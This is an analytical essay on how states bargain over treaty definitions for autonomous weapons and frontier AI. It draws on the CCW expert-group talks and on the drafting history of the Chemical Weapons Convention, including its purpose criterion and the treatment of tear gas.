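# How states use definitions in negotiations over autonomous weapons and frontier AI

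## What a treaty definition does, and the kinds of test it can use

An arms control treaty restricts a class of weapons or activities, and a definition determines what belongs to that class. The treaty does not restrict anything outside the definition, however closely it resembles what the definition covers. A government can therefore support a strict ban and keep its own program if the definition excludes that program.

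States now dispute such wording for both autonomous weapon systems and frontier AI. Autonomous weapon systems are, broadly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes whenever a company releases a better model. No treaty in force defines either term. Older treaties do define chemical weapons, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and most of the wording now proposed has a precedent in those treaties.

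### A ban, a definition and an exception

Take a sign at the gate of a stadium:

> No one may bring a weapon into the stadium. "Weapon" means any object designed to injure people. It does not include a police officer's pistol.

The sentence about bringing things in is a prohibition, which forbids an act. The sentence that begins "Weapon means" is a scope definition. It forbids nothing by itself, so without the prohibition visitors could bring in whatever they liked. The remark about the police pistol is an exclusion clause, which removes something the definition would otherwise cover.

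If the definition said "able" to hurt people instead of "designed" to, the guard would still keep out an ordinary visitor's pistol, but also glass bottles, umbrellas and walking sticks. The guard would have to judge what someone could do with an object rather than what its maker intended. The wording of the ban itself would stay the same. A visitor who wants to keep an umbrella therefore doesn't need to oppose the ban, and can even praise it, as long as "designed" stays in the definition.

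An exclusion clause ("it does not include umbrellas") could also let the umbrella in. A narrow word in the definition has the same effect, but an explicit exception is easier to notice, and somebody has to defend it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the same structure. Under Article I, as the US Departments of State and Commerce set it out in *Article I General Obligations*, each member undertakes never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article I does not define a chemical weapon. The definition is in Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Article II also lists exclusions, under the words "Does not mean". For example, Article I obliges members to destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, but Article II excludes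 any facility that can synthesize less than 1 tonne a year of the chemicals in question. A plant with a capacity of 900 kilograms a year therefore does not have to be destroyed, though other rules on those chemicals still apply to it.

The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons arranges these parts more loosely. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), opens with a "characterization", which in the Geneva talks means a provisional description that states have not accepted as a legal definition. (The later wording is in paragraph 25 of the group's September 2026 report.) The prohibitions come further down and are much narrower, so a weapon that fits the description is not automatically illegal. The draft forbids its use if, for instance, it is inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used in compliance with the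 laws of war, and attaches conditions to the rest. The chemical ban, by contrast, covers everything that meets its definition. How much a state gives up by accepting a broad definition therefore depends on the prohibition that goes with it. The draft also keeps open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but names none.

### Five kinds of test

The words "designed" and "able" belong to two of the five kinds of test that recur in these texts. Each kind requires an inspector to establish a different fact, and some of these facts are far easier to establish than others.

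A design test classifies an object by what its makers built it to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts munitions as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" through the toxic properties of what they release. An inspector therefore has to establish the makers' purpose. Some of the evidence is in the object itself. For example, a shell with a liquid filling and a bursting charge just big enough to spread it is hard to explain as anything other than a chemical weapon. The rest is in requirements documents and trial reports, which are usually held by the state under suspicion.

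A capability test classifies a thing by what it can do, regardless of its purpose. Under the same treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical that, through its action on life processes, "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm", whatever its origin or method of production. A laboratory can test a sample to determine whether a chemical qualifies. But the definition is broad. It covers chlorine, which cities use to disinfect drinking water, so few states would have joined a treaty that banned every toxic chemical.

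The drafters dealt with this by adding a use test, which classifies a thing by what its holder does or intends to do with it. Under the general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. A member state may use tear gas for domestic riot control, for example, but not as a method of warfare. The canister can be identical in both cases, so an inspector has to establish the holder's intention or observe the prohibited use.

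An effect test depends on what a weapon does. The first protocol to the CCW bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Applying the ban requires evidence of how a weapon injures people, from test firings or from surgeons. It is easy to switch from this kind of test to another without noticing. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, uses the "primary effect" wording in its list of obligations, but its summary of the protocol describes a ban on weapons "designed to injure" by such fragments. If a manufacturer gave a grenade a plastic case purely to save weight, and the grenade turned out to wound mainly by splinters of plastic, it would be banned under the effect test but not under the design test.

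The last kind of test is a technical threshold, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger, such as the 1-tonne line for chemical plants. For AI models the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. An inspector has to establish a number, and two parties may measure it differently, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines how to determine a plant's production capacity. It is the "nameplate" output, as demonstrated in one or more test runs under the best conditions, or, where no such figure exists, the output that engineers calculate from the design. Even a perfectly measured number is only a proxy for danger, because a plant just under the line could still produce enough nerve agent to kill a great many people.

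Definitions in force tend to mix these tests. The CCW's fourth protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness". This is a design test that refers to an effect, so a laser rangefinder that blinds a soldier by accident falls outside the ban. The December 2025 characterization of autonomous weapons is mainly a capability test. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. An added sentence about effect includes systems that can be used only to damage objects or to injure, even though the term being defined contains the word "lethal". The word "can" is awkward for an inspector because what a weapon can do without its operator may depend on a setting or a recent software update, unlike a chemical's properties, which are fixed.

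### Where states negotiate, and who checks

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their relevant chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of them. The UK government (2016) describes the aim of these visits as essentially to verify that a plant's declaration is accurate. According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any member that doubts another's compliance can also request a surprise "challenge inspection", which members have committed to accept at any time and anywhere, with no right of refusal.

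The CCW has no inspectorate. It consists of a framework with general provisions and five protocols, each on a type of weapon or its remnants, and members can negotiate further ones. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Iran and North Korea are not parties, and Egypt signed in 1981 but never joined. The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A definition therefore has to be tolerable to the parties that already own the weapons or are building them.

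Within the CCW, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group back to informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up the group, which first met in November 2017. Non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups can also take part. Its mandate from 2024 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be binding. The pace is slow, with UNODA listing ten days of meetings for 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

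That report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented this. The conference instead gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. Negotiators will therefore keep working on a definition without knowing what obligations will depend on it.

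Frontier AI has no forum of this kind. States have issued declarations at international summits, beginning with the one at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some places have binding law, such as the EU's AI Act. Each of these defines what it covers in its own way. No international body can inspect a country's data centres as the OPCW can inspect its chemical plants.

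### Six reference cases

Abstract wording is hard to judge without applying it to particular systems. The six systems below divide the work of an attack between people and machines at different points. Four are established types of weapon, some of them decades old. The attack drone with machine vision is newer, and the AI model is not a weapon.

| Case | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
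| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range | The crew switch it to automatic mode when they expect an attack, and can order it to hold fire | Searches with its own radar, classes approaching objects as threats, aims, fires, and stops when the threat is gone |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles while it searches) for use against radars | Operators choose the search area, load the types of radar signal that count as hostile, and launch | Circles, for hours if need be, compares the signals it receives with the stored types, and dives on a radar that matches |
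| SMArt 155, a German sensor-fuzed artillery shell | A gun crew fire it at a place where they believe there are armoured vehicles | Releases two submunitions, each of which scans the ground as it falls, fires a metal slug at a vehicle that fits its profile, and destroys itself if it finds none |
| A missile that its operator locks on to a target | A soldier finds a particular tank in the sight, locks the missile on to it and fires | Keeps track of that tank and steers into it |
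| A small attack drone with machine vision | A pilot flies it by video link, chooses a target and marks it on the screen; then jamming cuts the link | Keeps the marked object in view and completes the attack alone |
| A general-purpose AI model in a headquarters | Staff feed it reports and images, go through the targets it proposes, decide which to strike, and pass the order to a separate weapon | Sifts the material and produces a ranked list of targets; it fires nothing |

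With Phalanx, Harpy and SMArt 155, people decide where and when to attack and what kind of target to attack, and the machine selects the particular object to hit. The systems differ in how long the machine operates on its own and over how large an area. A SMArt submunition scans a small patch of ground for the short time it takes to fall. Harpy can cover a wide area for hours, during which the situation on the ground may change completely. Phalanx may stay in automatic mode for a long time with a crew beside it, but an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to intervene.

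The missile and the drone are alike in that a person picked the particular target before the machine took over. Whether the drone ever selects a target itself depends on what its software does if the marked truck disappears behind trees. If the software stops searching, the pilot made the last choice of target. If it searches again and finds a different truck, the drone has selected a target that no person chose. Both versions could use the same airframe, so an inspector could not tell them apart without examining the code.

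A design test for weapons misses the AI model because its developers built it to summarize documents and write software. The December 2025 characterization misses it too, because it requires a "functionally integrated combination" with a weapon, and the model is not part of one. An officer approves every strike, but how much that approval is worth depends on whether the officer has an hour or twenty seconds for each name on the list, and the time available is not a property of the model. A training-compute threshold, however, could cover the same model without any reference to war.

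## Why states bargain over definitions, and how to tell strategy from honest disagreement

States build or use every weapon in those six cases. The US Navy relies on Phalanx, Israel builds Harpy and the German army uses SMArt 155, so whether a treaty's definition covers one of these weapons affects what that country stands to lose. Governments therefore have a motive to bargain over definitions besides wanting to describe the technology accurately. It is harder to tell how much this motive explains their behaviour, because a government that is honestly confused can propose the same wording.

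### The incentive argument

In its simplest form the argument rests on three premises:

1. A rule costs a state only the systems that the rule covers.
2. States hold different systems.
3. Supporting a restriction brings diplomatic credit, whatever the restriction covers.

If so, each state does best with a definition that covers its rivals' systems but not its own. It can then publicly support a ban without giving up any of its own systems.

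Delegates argued in much these terms during the GGE's last session before the Review Conference. The draft excluded a system from the characterization if the people planning or carrying out an attack determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair proposed requiring them to determine "the moment of engagement" as well, so that the characterization would cover weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Turkey's delegate objected to this "stricter and narrower exit door" because it might no longer exclude loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons. The British delegate didn't want the characterization to cover munitions that armed forces already use. Singapore's delegate mentioned missiles and torpedoes, and India's mentioned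 cruise missiles. Pakistan, India's main rival, called the same addition the most important improvement in the text.

All three premises have weak points. France's ambassador noted that a weapon outside the characterization remains subject to the laws of war. But those laws bind its owner with or without a new instrument, and the premise concerns what a new rule would add. Delegates probably expected it to add something, since they spent an afternoon on a few words. The bigger problem for the premise is that a rule can affect weapons outside its definition. A ban on one loitering munition may put foreign buyers off the next model. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that even non-binding declarations can, over time, shape how states behave and what they expect of each other. An inspector who comes to look at a restricted weapon may also see a secret,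 unrestricted one beside it. A government can therefore have reasons to resist a rule that covers none of its own weapons.

States' arsenals differ only partly. Many navies have automatic defence guns, and guided missiles are commonplace. Military powers that own the same weapons share an interest in exempting them, so the dispute is between states that have those weapons and states that don't. Turkey, Britain, Singapore, India, South Korea and the United States, which are not a bloc, were among the states that objected to "the moment of engagement". A government that plans to buy loitering munitions in five years has a reason to protect them now. But treaties can last for decades, and a government that doesn't know what it will own in 2045 has some reason to want a definition that is fair to everybody.

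A narrow restriction earns a government less diplomatic credit from people who read the subparagraphs than from newspaper readers who learn that it "backs a ban on killer robots." Ireland's delegate called the exclusion clause a "loophole" in front of the whole room, and Switzerland's asked what exactly the narrower wording should exclude. Some governments don't seek this credit at all. The United States and Russia, for instance, openly opposed a binding protocol.

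Even if all three premises hold, a state may gain by restricting its own weapon, because its rivals then have to give theirs up too. Bangladesh's delegate described arms control as "a calculation of security", in which states accept limits when limits serve them better than the weapons do. For example, two neighbours may each prefer that neither has loitering munitions rather than both.

### A worked example

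In this illustration, which uses invented figures, States A and B are deciding which of three classes of weapon a ban should cover. Each number is what a state gains from restricting that class on both sides, minus what it loses. If they reach no agreement, both score zero.

Defence guns protect both states' ships, so a ban on them would hurt both. State A has a large stock of loitering munitions, which State B fears. Neither state fields the third class, machines that nobody can recall after launch, and each would like to be sure that the other never will.

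| What the definition covers | Net gain to A | Net gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence guns | −4 | −3 |
| Loitering munitions | −2 | +2 |
| Unrecallable machines | +1 | +1 |
| Loitering munitions and unrecallable machines | −1 | +3 |
| All three | −5 | 0 |

Under consensus, either state can block a definition that leaves it below zero, so only the ban on unrecallable machines survives. (China described a similar class in a 2018 paper.) Bundling that ban with one on loitering munitions doesn't help, because A would still lose 1, and the two combinations missing from the table leave both states worse off. Both governments can praise the resulting ban, though it removes no weapon from any arsenal. They could have reached this outcome without deceiving anyone, each voting on an honest assessment of its own security.

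A payment alone would not give B a reason to seek A's consent to a wider ban. Adding loitering munitions to the ban is worth 2 to B, and A would want at least 2 to accept it, so the payment would leave neither state better off. B has to offer something that A values more than B loses by giving it. Suppose A wants its loitering munitions mainly to attack B's long-range radars, and B offers to move the radars back from the border. If B loses 1 by moving them and A gains 3, the wider ban plus the side deal gives each state 2, compared with 1 under the narrow ban. Defence guns would still be left out, because banning them would leave the two states worse off by a total of 7, and neither would gain anything with which to compensate the other.

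A majority vote requires a third state. If that state, C, owns no loitering munitions and fears them as B does, B and C can outvote A and adopt the wider definition. But A can refuse to join the agreement. B's gain depended on A giving up its loitering munitions, so B may get the definition it wanted and still face the same threat.

Campaigners against landmines accepted this risk. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* recounts that they left the CCW after a single failed review conference, in 1996, and that opponents of cluster munitions did the same a decade later. The landmine negotiations that followed allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. China, India and Russia stayed away. In such cases, campaigners hope that stigma will influence states that don't join. It does have an effect,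 but a much less dependable one than their signature would.

### Precise words and vague words

Negotiators can also escape the deadlock by finding a word that A can read narrowly and B broadly. Park and Konken (2022), in *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity*, describe this "constructive ambiguity" as defining treaty terms with deliberately ambiguous words. The argument over "the moment of engagement" nearly produced an example. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, so that the clause would not cover existing munitions. Brazil wanted a broad characterization, but it liked the phrase too, because it cared about whether battlefield conditions had changed since someone chose the target. India's delegate asked what the phrase meant and where it came from.

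Abbott and colleagues define a precise rule as one that narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation, and they say vagueness in treaties is generally "a deliberate choice" rather than bad drafting. Within a country, a vague standard such as "drive carefully" works because courts decide what it means in each case. In most international agreements, the states that must obey a vague rule also interpret it. Even so, a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. In their example, a motorist who normally drives at 50 miles an hour takes "drive slowly" to mean 10 below normal and slows to 40, whereas a speed limit of 55 would change nothing. Precise wording can also create exceptions and loopholes, and exclusion clauses are often the most exact sentences in a treaty.

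*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) studied a random sample of 234 agreements and separated two problems that negotiators face. In a distribution problem, several agreements would be better than none, but states strongly prefer different ones. In a coordination problem, states must all do the same thing, or some would be better off with no agreement. Vague wording can solve a distribution problem on its own. For example, if one country takes "child" in a child labour treaty to mean under 18 and another takes it to mean under 15, both still prefer the treaty to nothing. Similarly, the American Convention on Human Rights protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". Negotiators added "in general" because 12 of the 23 member states of the Organization of American States permitted abortion in some cases.

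Vague language is especially risky in arms control between rivals. If a treaty told two superpowers only to "reduce ballistic weapons", one might scrap half its missiles and the other a handful, and the first would regret signing. This fits the pattern in the sample, where the coders classed 19 per cent of security agreements as vague, compared with 39 per cent of human rights agreements and 2 per cent of economic ones. Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, argues that states intending to cooperate can rationally choose vague language, so vagueness alone is no sign of bad faith.

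Autonomous weapons raise both problems. Loose wording is tolerable if the worry is that machines will kill civilians, because one army's caution does some good whatever other armies do. But if states are worried about a rival's loitering munitions, loose wording puts whoever reads it strictly at a disadvantage. In the example above, B might scrap its few loitering munitions while A decides that its own large stock isn't covered.

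Some security agreements have used deliberate ambiguity. The 1994 Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine security assurances as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, argues that the drafters made it ambiguous on purpose so that all the signatories could achieve important goals. Russia violated the memorandum, but Ukraine can still cite its text. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, also finds intentional ambiguity in Resolution 1441, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 to demand that Iraq account for its weapons. Many observers took the vote as a sign of unity, but within months the Council's members were disputing whether the resolution permitted an invasion.

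The case against vague wording is that it postpones a dispute and weakens the rule in the meantime. In June 2026 an unnamed US official defended a loosely worded memorandum with Iran by saying that the understandings between the two sides mattered more than the document. Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied that Iran might or might not comply with the written provisions but would almost certainly ignore unwritten ones. Linos and Pegram (2016) offer some systematic evidence in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, which examines whether states act on the flexible wording that negotiators use to settle controversial points. They report in their summary that firm standards can change behaviour even in a non-binding agreement, while vague compromises at best do not help and at worst draw effort away from the task. Their evidence comes from outside arms control, and rivals in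 arms control have even more reason to exploit loose wording.

Vagueness may also make cautious governments promise less. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg 2023) found that ambiguity leads states to make cautious pledges, which are easier to keep, and that some of those states would pledge more under clearer terms. A navy that can't tell whether a definition covers its torpedoes is likely to ask for weaker rules on everything the definition might cover.

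### Telling strategy from honest disagreement

Sometimes a government is open about its interest in a definition. Turkey's delegate named the kinds of weapon at stake and said that the exclusion clause was "dear to our heart". More often a government gives a technical or legal reason for a narrow definition, and the reason may be genuine.

Technical uncertainty is a plausible honest reason for states to disagree over a definition, since a software update can change how autonomous a weapon is. South Korea's delegate doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances of an engagement in advance, because so much moves on a battlefield. A government that is only unsure should welcome test cases and a clause that allows later revision. Its mistakes also shouldn't always favor it, so its proposed definitions should sometimes cover its own weapons by accident.

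States may also propose a definition because they already use it. Waibel notes in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements* that states reuse established language, which saves effort and adds certainty but may have a "dark side". A delegation that copies a definition from its own military doctrine knows how its lawyers will read it. If copying fully explains the choice, the definition should stay the same when the state's weapons change. But whoever wrote the doctrine may have chosen the definition to suit the state's weapons, in which case the strategy predates the negotiations.

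States showed legal caution when the chair proposed to limit the characterization to systems that can engage a target "with lethal force". Panama and Austria, which wanted a binding protocol, objected that the laws of war neither define nor commonly use the term. Russia, which did not want a protocol, made nearly the same objection. Because governments with opposite aims found the same fault, it was probably real. But Panama and Austria preferred to drop the phrase, which would have kept the scope wide, while Russia suggested "lethal consequences", which would have kept lethality as a condition.

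A government may also fear for its civilian industry. If so, it would probably ask for exceptions for components, software and research rather than for finished weapons, and countries with a technology sector but no weapons program would probably ask for the same exceptions. This test works badly for frontier AI, because a company can sell the same model to a bank and an army.

An exclusion that matches a state's own arsenal is the most obvious sign of strategy, but it is weak evidence on its own. Koremenos and Hong cite research showing that liberal democracies attach more reservations to human rights treaties than other states do, apparently because they want to promise only what they intend to deliver. A government that planned to ignore a treaty would not need to check it against its own weapons. The match is stronger evidence when the exclusion has no other reasonable justification.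 For example, a state might exempt loitering munitions that hunt radars, which it makes, but restrict those that hunt vehicles, which its rival makes, even though both select their targets in the same way.

The timing of a change in position is better evidence of whether a state is acting strategically. If a government defends a broad definition for years, then asks for an exception after buying a loitering munition, neither inherited doctrine nor legal caution explains why it changed its position then. It might have learned something from operating the weapon. One could check this by asking whether the exception also exempts comparable systems that only its rivals own.

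Comparing the definitions a state uses in different forums is useful mainly for testing its claim that a broad definition is unworkable. A defence ministry might require a special review at home for any weapon that selects its own targets, but argue in Geneva that only machines that cannot be recalled count as autonomous. The difference could be innocent, since a ministry can amend its own directive at will but cannot do that with a treaty. Even so, the ministry cannot credibly claim that a broad definition is unworkable, because it already works with one.

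Comparing an exclusion with the reason given for it can also help tell strategy from honest disagreement. At the GGE's last session, China's delegate worried that the characterization would cover a device for marking targets or lighting up the battlefield that killed someone only in extreme circumstances. The proposed remedy was to limit the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". That would exclude the lighting device, but probably also Harpy, which was designed to destroy radars, and Phalanx, which stops missiles. A much narrower exception would have met the stated concern. The extra breadth might be strategic, or it might only reflect hasty drafting.

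### Campaigners choose definitions too

Campaigners, like governments, pick definitions for their effects. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, treats messaging as part of strategy, along with the choice of partners and targets. The name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched in 2013, is one such choice. "Killer robots" attracts reporters and conveys the danger in two words, but it also sounds like science fiction, which helps opponents argue that the weapons don't exist yet and that talks are premature.

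Campaigners borrowed their main legal argument from the fight against landmines. They argue that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate because a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that, by this argument, an autonomous weapon becomes acceptable once people consider it capable of telling them apart. A definition built on the argument would exempt systems as their sensors improved, and the states with the best engineers would benefit first. Rosert and Sauer would instead give priority to the argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. That objection does not weaken as the machine gets more accurate, though it is less obvious how it applies to a weapon that attacks only radars.

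Campaigners against autonomous weapons face the same trade-off as A and B. A definition that covers loitering munitions would matter on the battlefield, but it gives states that own them a reason to block the treaty or stay out of it. A ban limited to machines that can't be recalled would bring in nearly every state but change very little. The landmine and blinding-laser campaigns had an easier task because each could point to a recognizable type of weapon and a characteristic injury, and autonomous weapons have neither. One response is to require human control over every attack, whatever the weapon, instead of listing forbidden machines. By 2019 the campaign against autonomous weapons had begun to take this approach in its treaty proposals. It would give negotiators less reason to argue over which machines count and more reason to argue over how much control is enough.

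## Definition by intended use: how the Chemical Weapons Convention was drafted

A treaty can define what it bans by what the owner intends to do with it, instead of listing forbidden objects. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way because industry needs many of the chemicals that an army would use to make poison gas. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the treaty, decided by consensus, so the wording also had to suit the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons.

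### How Article II classifies a drum of chemicals

Manufacturers use the chemical thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink and textile dyeing. A single reaction with hydrochloric acid turns it into sulphur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War, which blisters the skin and lungs. An ink factory and a weapons plant could buy the same chemical from the same supplier.

Under Article II, the drum starts out as a chemical weapon. The definition covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), and thiodiglycol is a precursor. The drum escapes the definition only if its holder intends it for one of the "purposes not prohibited":

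- industry, farming, research, medicine or other peaceful purposes, such as making ink
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks with real nerve agent
- military purposes that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuelling a rocket with hydrazine, which happens to be toxic
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The types and quantities of the chemical must also fit the purpose. Suppose an ink factory uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and has 300 tonnes in its warehouse. Even if the owner says it is all for ink, the exception fails because 300 tonnes would last 60 years. An agriculture ministry could not justify keeping any amount of sarin, a nerve agent, because that type of chemical has no use in farming.

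An inspector can weigh drums, compare the total with the factory's order book and look for equipment that ink-making doesn't require. The condition on types and quantities makes that evidence legally relevant. Without that condition, the definition would depend entirely on the owner's word, because an inspector can't observe an intention.

The definition applies to the parts of a weapon "together or separately". A precursor counts as a chemical weapon even if its owner has no shells, and so does an empty shell designed to spread poison. Without this wording, a government could keep the chemicals in one depot and the shells in another, and claim to own no chemical weapons.

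### Purposes, lists or toxicity figures

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Once diplomats tried to ban possession too, they had to distinguish weapons from ordinary chemicals. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces the first complete version of the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by its intended use, to a draft treaty before the disarmament conference of 1932–34. That conference failed, but the idea survived in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The U.S. government's analysis of the chemical treaty summarizes the 1972 convention as banning biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification.

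Negotiators also considered banning only a list of identified chemicals. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a Japanese draft of 1974 that took this approach. Japan doubted that states could agree at once on how to verify a comprehensive ban, so its list would have grown as inspection methods improved. Inspectors would have had a clear task from the start, but any poison missing from the list would have stayed legal until it was added. By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in bilateral talks that the ban should be comprehensive, which seemed to end the idea of starting with a partial one.

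Toxicity was another possible basis for the definition. A paper that the United States (1983) submitted to the talks sorted chemicals by median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. It classed a chemical as "super-toxic lethal" if that dose, injected under the skin, was at most 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and as "other lethal" up to 10 milligrams. It also contained the exception for permitted purposes, including the words about types and quantities, in almost its final form. When Vice-President George Bush presented the full American draft, CD/500, on 18 April 1984, he called purpose the "principal criterion" for telling banned activities from permitted ones, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984). Negotiators later dropped the toxicity classes, and the final definition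 of a toxic chemical sets no dose.

The purpose test suited countries with large chemical industries. The Soviet Union's allies proposed to stop commercial production of the whole family of compounds with a methyl-phosphorus bond, because nerve agents are made from them. Western governments refused because the ban would have interfered with legitimate manufacturing. Under a purpose test, their companies could keep making the same compounds as long as they accepted inspection. China wanted to go further and base the definition on the term "chemical warfare agent", which it thought expressed the purpose test better, but no other delegation took this up.

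The longest argument over a single term concerned binary weapons. A binary shell holds two chemicals that are less dangerous apart and mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The United States was developing such shells and began final assembly of one type in December 1987. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the definition to name binary weapons explicitly. The Americans replied that the general definition already covered them, and Bernauer's account largely supports this. Both ingredients are precursors, the finished shell is a specially designed munition, and the definition of a toxic chemical applies however the chemical is produced, including inside a shell in flight. Bernauer complains that hostility to the American program had shaped the discussion more than any technical difficulty.

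The final text mentions binary systems in its definition of a precursor. By then the United States had agreed with Moscow to stop producing chemical weapons. The mention had almost no legal effect, because the general wording already banned binary weapons. The two sides had fought over it for years, presumably because naming the weapon would have singled out the country that was building it.

The Conference's 39 members agreed on the treaty on 3 September 1992, as the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992) recorded. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and entered into force on 29 April 1997.

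### Tear gas: lawful for police, banned in war

Police forces almost everywhere use tear gas. In Vietnam, American troops used large quantities of CS, a common tear gas, against people in tunnels and bunkers. They also sprayed herbicides to strip the enemy of cover and destroy crops. Many governments considered both practices chemical warfare. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to adopt a definition of chemical weapons broad enough to include tear gas and herbicides. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

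The American position predates the Vietnam War. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* notes that US officials argued after the First World War that irritants were different from lethal gas, and calls their view "not opportunistic". President Ford made a limited version of it policy with Executive Order 11850 of 8 April 1975, just before the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. The order renounced the first use of riot control agents in war except in "defensive military modes to save lives", such as controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrew, or responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) notes that even in these cases troops need the president's approval in advance.

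CD/500 went much further than this order by excluding from the definition any chemical outside the two lethal classes that a member used for domestic law enforcement and riot control. Since the treaty's bans apply to "chemical weapons", tear gas would have been exempt from all of them. An army could have fired artillery shells filled with CS at enemy trenches if its country's police also used CS. Australia proposed a similar exemption in March 1992, listing CS and two other tear gases as examples.

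That month *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), an editorial in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, set out the alternatives. The treaty could allow tear gas only for domestic policing, or also for similar tasks in areas that an army firmly controls, such as a prison camp. It could add a few uses outside those areas, such as rescuing aircrew. Or it could exempt tear gas altogether, as the American and Australian drafts did. The editorial noted that the intermediate options would be enough for the 1975 order, and doubted that either government wanted unrestricted gas warfare. The drafts might have gone further than necessary because the governments wanted to avoid declaring stocks, or because the United States had long not counted tear gas as a chemical weapon.

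Supporters of the exemption said that a ban on something so widely available would be hard to enforce, and that irritants could spare lives, including those of enemy soldiers. The historical record supported their opponents, since armies had mostly used tear gas to make conventional weapons deadlier, for example by driving soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. The editors noted that, from the First World War onwards, its use in combat had come before every significant outbreak of lethal chemical warfare. They also worried about drugs then in development that could paralyse or disorient people. The American exemption would have covered any of these drugs that police adopted and that fell outside the lethal classes. The lawyer Antonia Handler Chayes pressed the same concern in a letter to a National Security Council official, calling the issues "extraordinarily important" while conceding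 that they might not be the official's highest priority (Chayes, 1992).

Negotiators settled how to treat riot control agents, such as tear gas, only in June 1992. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman credits a paper that twelve delegations had presented on 4 June. Article I would include a separate sentence in which each member undertakes not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The drafters also defined a riot control agent, roughly as a chemical not listed in the convention's schedules whose irritating or disabling effects soon disappear once exposure ends, and required members to declare which ones they hold. Some delegations wanted members to declare much more, including the munitions, and others wanted no declarations.

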